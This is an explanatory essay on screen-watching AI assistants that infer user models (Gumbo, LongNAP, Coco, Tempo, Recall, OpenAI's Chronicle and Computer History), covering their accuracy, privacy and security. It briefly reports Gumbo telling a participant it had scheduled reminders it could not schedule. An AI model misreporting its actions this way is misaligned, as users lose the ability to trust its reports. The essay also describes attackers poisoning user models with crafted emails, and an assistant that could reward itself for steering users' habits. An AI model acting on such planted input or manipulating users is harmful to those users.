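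### A written list of guesses about one person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches someone's screen and keeps a list of plain-English statements about that person. The paper calls this list a general user model because it draws on every program the person uses, whereas YouTube's model of a viewer covers only YouTube. Each statement has a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the program might record that a friend has invited the user to a wedding (confidence 1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4).

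When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot, and an AI model that can read images describes what the user saw and did. A privacy filter keeps or discards the description. A language model then explains what the activity suggests about the user, turns the explanation into a statement and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10. It also estimates how soon the statement will go out of date, since "is debugging a memory leak" expires much faster than "is a PhD student". The program searches its list for related statements, favoring recent ones. The language model rewrites these using the new evidence and can raise or lower its confidence in them.

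In one of the paper's examples, the list includes "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program replaces that statement with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at a confidence of 10. The new statement interprets behavior that the old one only described. The recipes might be a short break that helps the user write. The designers in the midnight news example at least wrote down their assumptions as percentages, but here the assumptions are somewhere inside a language model.

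An assistant called Gumbo uses the list to offer help without waiting for a request. After the paper's first author received a real wedding invitation, it found a place to rent a suit on his budget. To decide whether to interrupt, Gumbo estimates the probability P that a suggestion is useful, its benefit B, the cost C₁ of a useless interruption and the cost C₂ of withholding useful help. It interrupts when

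P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

Suppose B is 6, C₁ is 4 and C₂ is 2. Gumbo then interrupts if P is above 4/12, or 33%. If it underestimates how annoying interruptions are and sets C₁ at 2, the threshold falls to 20%. The reasoning is much like that in the hotel-booking example of Russell's assistance game, but here a language model estimates all four numbers from what it has inferred about the user, so one wrong inference can distort them all.

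### How accurate the statements were

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the model on email. Eighteen people each gave it their last 200 messages and marked a sample of its statements as right or wrong. On average, 76% were right, including all of those with a confidence of 10. Two versions that lacked some of the steps for searching and revising old statements scored 73% and 74%.

The scores are close partly because it is easy to say true things about people. For example, the statement that the user knew investments could lose money counted as correct. The full system's confidence ratings were more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and giving every statement a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, and the version that could revise statements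 but not search for old ones scored 0.36.

Even 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 that the system would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79%, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would have scored. Shaikh and colleagues describe these results as calibrated too, which seems generous. Most of the error came from too little confidence. That is safer than too much confidence if an assistant asks when it is unsure, but this one didn't ask, although one participant suggested that it should.

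The privacy filter draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. Before the program keeps an observation, a language model identifies what kind of data it contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then compares this with what the user has shared before. For example, if a professor has never shared financial details with anyone but a spouse, the filter should block a screen showing a bank password.

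In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, or about 39 per 1,000. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another flagged three statements and complained that the program had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests. In the screen test, the filter let through sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people, although telling a friend about an illness does not mean agreeing to let a computer keep a record of it.

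Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. In one of these, Gumbo planned a cross-country move around the participant's budget, move-in date and worries. Another 21% of suggestions were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no way to do that. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

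### Predicting the next two minutes

A later system, LongNAP, predicts what a person will do next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on 1.9 million phone screenshots, collected from 20 people over a month. An AI model turned the images into 360,000 short descriptions of actions. LongNAP reads the last 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past and predicts the next eight, which cover about two minutes. Another language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the person did.

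LongNAP's predictions scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best general-purpose model tested. About 17% scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions were right and some details were wrong. That share rose to 26% among the tenth of cases where LongNAP was most confident. This is impressive given how many things a person might do next, but an assistant that acted on even its most confident predictions would usually do something the user wasn't about to do.

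One of the two most predictable people used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP could not have made anyone more predictable, because the screenshots came from 2021. But the researchers have released a version that keeps learning as it watches, and a simple assistant called SleepWalk that carries out the predicted actions. If someone combined the two, the assistant could open a page because it predicted the user would, and then count the visit as a success. That would reward it for steering people toward their existing habits.

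In *Deep Personalization* (2026), Shao, Bian and colleagues built Coco, an assistant that learns when its help is welcome. Coco treats an accepted suggestion as a success and a dismissed one as a mistake. It also looks back for times when the user got stuck or kept repeating a step, and if it didn't offer help then, it counts that as a mistake too. This assumes that struggling users want help, which may not be true of someone practicing a new skill.

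Ten people used Coco for a week, and the F1 score for its timing rose from 0.20 to 0.52. This score combines the share of Coco's offers that people wanted with the share of wanted help that it offered. A system would score about 0.5 if people wanted half its offers and it offered half the help they wanted.

In a separate test with simulated users, Coco also became more intrusive. With the AI model used in the week-long study, it offered help at about 5% of the moments when the user didn't want any before it learned from feedback, and at about 25% afterward. Shao and colleagues call the new rate "slightly higher", but a user who mostly wants to be left alone would notice the increase.

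### Microsoft Recall

In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds so that people can search for things they have seen. Recall collects the evidence that a general user model would need, though it doesn't infer what its user wants.

Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reports that early testers found Microsoft's Recall kept its screenshots alongside a large unencrypted database of users' PC activity that was "trivially easy to steal". On June 7, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and promised to encrypt the database and require users to prove their identity before searching it. The programmer Willison (2024), in *7th June 2024*, called the decision "a very good call". Engadget reports that Microsoft also delayed the release to its Windows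 testers.

That September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the rebuilt version. Recall stores each screenshot with the time, the window's title and how long the person used the app. It encrypts all screenshots and processes them in a protected part of the computer's memory. It never saves private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude other apps and sites, delete screenshots from any period or remove Recall. A filter for passwords and card numbers is on by default, but Microsoft says only that it "helps reduce" how many Recall stores.

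The new design did not end the security dispute. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that a researcher who had broken the first version also got data out of the second, using only an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. Both accounts can be true, because Recall has to decrypt its records for a logged-in user, and other software running under the same login may then be able to read them.

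In October 2026, Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that saves and searches only what the user selects. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) compares it with Recall. Even this milder version of Recall has critics. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quotes someone who had "never in my life wanted a tool like Recall".

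### What OpenAI's assistants record

OpenAI has gone further than Microsoft by using recorded activity to guide an assistant. In April 2026 it released Chronicle, which gave its coding assistant, Codex, memories based on screenshots (Neowin, *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*). In August it added a feature called Computer History to ChatGPT on the Mac. OpenAI's announcement said the feature lets ChatGPT "learn from everything you do on your computer" (quoted in Windows Central, *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*).

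| Product | What it records | Default | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Screenshots | Off | Stays on the PC, encrypted |
| Chronicle | Screenshots | Off | Deletes screenshots after six hours; keeps unencrypted memories on the Mac |
| Computer History | Clicks, typing, shortcuts and switches between apps | Off | OpenAI's servers turn it into memories, which stay on the Mac unencrypted |
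| Appshots (ChatGPT) | One window, when the user presses two keys | Records nothing until asked | Goes into the chat |
| Project Pantheon | Items the user selects | No automatic recording | Users can search it later |

Computer History takes no screenshots, but a record of typing can include emails and private messages. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI says it neither keeps the recorded events after processing them nor uses them for training. However, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle* page, the company may use Chronicle's memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that other programs running under the same Mac account may be able to read Computer History's memory files. Neither feature is available in the European Union or Britain, according to *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) and OpenAI's own page.

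In *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), a reviewer for the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 tested Computer History by asking ChatGPT what they had been doing before their lunch break, without saying when lunch was. ChatGPT found no activity between about 12:01 and 12:48, assumed this gap was the lunch break and worked out how much of an article the reviewer had finished by then. The guess was helpful, but a phone call or a walk would have left the same gap.

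### Purpose, questions and reasons

Defenders of these assistants can argue that ads and feeds are poor precedents because an assistant has a different purpose. The formula behind an ad bid has no term for the customer's benefit, while Gumbo's formula starts with it. This matters because Gumbo's formula doesn't favor the more expensive boots.

But Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed that a well-meaning company can still wrongly infer what people want from what they do. The LongNAP researchers acknowledge that people who procrastinate may not want an assistant that helps them do it.

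Outsiders can also exploit an assistant whose maker means well. The phishing email in the first study changed a user model by accident, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could do this deliberately. An advertiser might send someone emails written to make the assistant infer that they love cruises, much as publishers wrote posts to suit Facebook's formula.

An assistant can also ask people what they want, which a recommender rarely does, but the answers help only if the assistant can apply them. In Coco's test with simulated users, the researchers gave some versions an accurate description of when each user wanted help. With the model from the week-long study, the description alone produced an F1 score of 0.39, while learning from feedback produced 0.48. The description was complete, since it determined the right answers, but the model couldn't tell from its general terms whether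 help was welcome at a particular moment. People's general instructions about their own lives will usually be less complete.

Assistants can also learn people's reasons, while a feed mostly sees clicks. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the example of someone researching a new city, who has a spreadsheet of costs and is texting a partner about schools. The person may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer belong. The researchers argue that more data or better models can't always settle which it is.

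Tempo is a program that infers long-term goals from screenshots and lets the user correct them. Fourteen people tried it for a week. Some could tell that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was. Several accepted validating goals without checking the evidence. People's accounts of their reasons are therefore valuable evidence, but an assistant that suggests reasons can influence those accounts, and flattery makes this worse.

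### Payment and storage

When users pay, the company has less reason to sell their attention. OpenAI launched Computer History only for subscribers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, which carry no ads. But business models change, and ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026. A company short of money might find it hard not to use a detailed list of each user's plans and worries. If Zuboff is right about the Nest thermostat, charging for a product doesn't guarantee that a company will leave its customers' data unused.

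Keeping the data on the user's device is a stronger safeguard, because the company can't sell or hand over what it never receives. Coco's observer ran on a single high-end graphics card in the user's computer, so the screenshots never left the computer. An abusive partner who knows the PIN or a malicious program on the same account may still be able to read locally stored records. Before adopting an assistant that "stays on the device", people should also check which data stays there, since Computer History stores its memories on the Mac but sends the events behind them to OpenAI.

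### Other people on the screen, and being watched

None of these safeguards obtains consent from the other people on the screen. Gumbo's moving plan drew on a participant's conversations with a roommate. The roommate presumably had not agreed to take part, and neither had the quiz users' friends in the Cambridge Analytica case. A human secretary who reads your mail also learns about your friends, but forgets most of it and doesn't keep a searchable list. An assistant could discard statements about other people, but it would then be worse at planning a move with a roommate.

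People may also behave differently when they are being watched. In the Tempo study, one participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp entirely. A system that treated that week as normal would overestimate how much these people liked to work. An assistant could try to allow for this, as Robbie does in Russell's paperclip game. Someone who blocks WhatsApp because they are being observed may be showing how they wish they behaved, which is useful if the assistant treats it as a wish rather than a habit.

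The effect faded for some participants during the week, and one forgot that Tempo was running. People who forget it is running behave more naturally, but they also won't think to use the pause button.

The precedents are therefore a good guide to how these assistants can misread people, because an assistant faces the same ambiguity in more areas of life. They are less useful for predicting companies' motives, at least while users pay for the assistant and keep their own data. This difference matters because a company that profits from a mistake has little reason to look for it.

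### What narrower designs cost

Designers can reduce the risks by having an assistant watch less, keep less or ask more. Few studies have measured how much these changes reduce accuracy, and some of the figures below come from experiments designed for other purposes.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to describe their lives first (Tempo) | 79% of goals rated accurate | 80% |
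| Same change, judged by whether goals reflected people's priorities | 73% rated positively | 87% |
| Watch email instead of the whole screen (general user model) | 79% of statements right | 76% |
| Stop searching the person's past (LongNAP, five people) | Score of 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Train on other people instead of the user (LongNAP, same five people) | Score of 0.38 | 0.26 |

Asking users some questions first looks like the best trade-off. Tempo's users answered twelve questions about topics such as their roles, routines and sources of stress, but did not have to list their goals. The answers barely changed the factual accuracy of the goals Tempo inferred, but brought them much closer to what people cared about. Tempo still made mistakes. It apparently inferred too much from one participant's answers, and the participant had to point out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer".

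User models that people can read and correct give them more control. Tempo shows the chain of activities behind each goal, and 93% of participants found that this made its reasoning clear enough, compared with 43% for a version that showed only the screenshots. Once a user edits a goal, Tempo can't change it without their permission. But each participant had only one editing session, so nobody knows whether corrections improve later guesses. Reading a system's guesses about you can also be unpleasant. In the Gumbo study, one participant marked as correct a statement that they were unhappy with their job.

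Limiting an assistant to one purpose may make it only slightly less accurate but much less useful. The email and screen tests had different participants, and the accuracy gap of three percentage points is well within the margin of error. Some people in the email test said that their inboxes didn't represent their lives. An assistant that sees only email can miss most of what matters to its user, even if most of what it says is right. Appshots and Project Pantheon let the user choose the evidence, but they can't offer help that the user hasn't thought to ask for, which was what Gumbo's users liked most.

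LongNAP performed worse when it couldn't search the person's past behavior, which gives a rough idea of how much deleting that history might degrade an assistant. The drop probably understates the effect of deleting everything, because that version had still trained on two weeks of the person's behavior. Deletion also has to cover what the assistant inferred from the data. Computer History keeps its raw events for up to 48 hours, but the memories made from them remain until the user deletes them. The general user model keeps statements whose confidence has fallen to zero, so that users can see its earlier inferences.

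On-device processing has no row in the table because none of these studies compared the same assistant on a personal computer and on a company's servers. In LongNAP, a small open model trained on one person's data beat a larger commercial model that had only been given examples of that person's past behavior, which is somewhat encouraging for running assistants on-device. But the training ran on the researchers' servers and used Google's Gemini to score the predictions. If personal training is too demanding for a home computer, an assistant may have to rely on a model trained on other people. In the last row of the table, a model trained on ten other people was about a third less accurate than a personal one, though a model trained on thousands might come closer.
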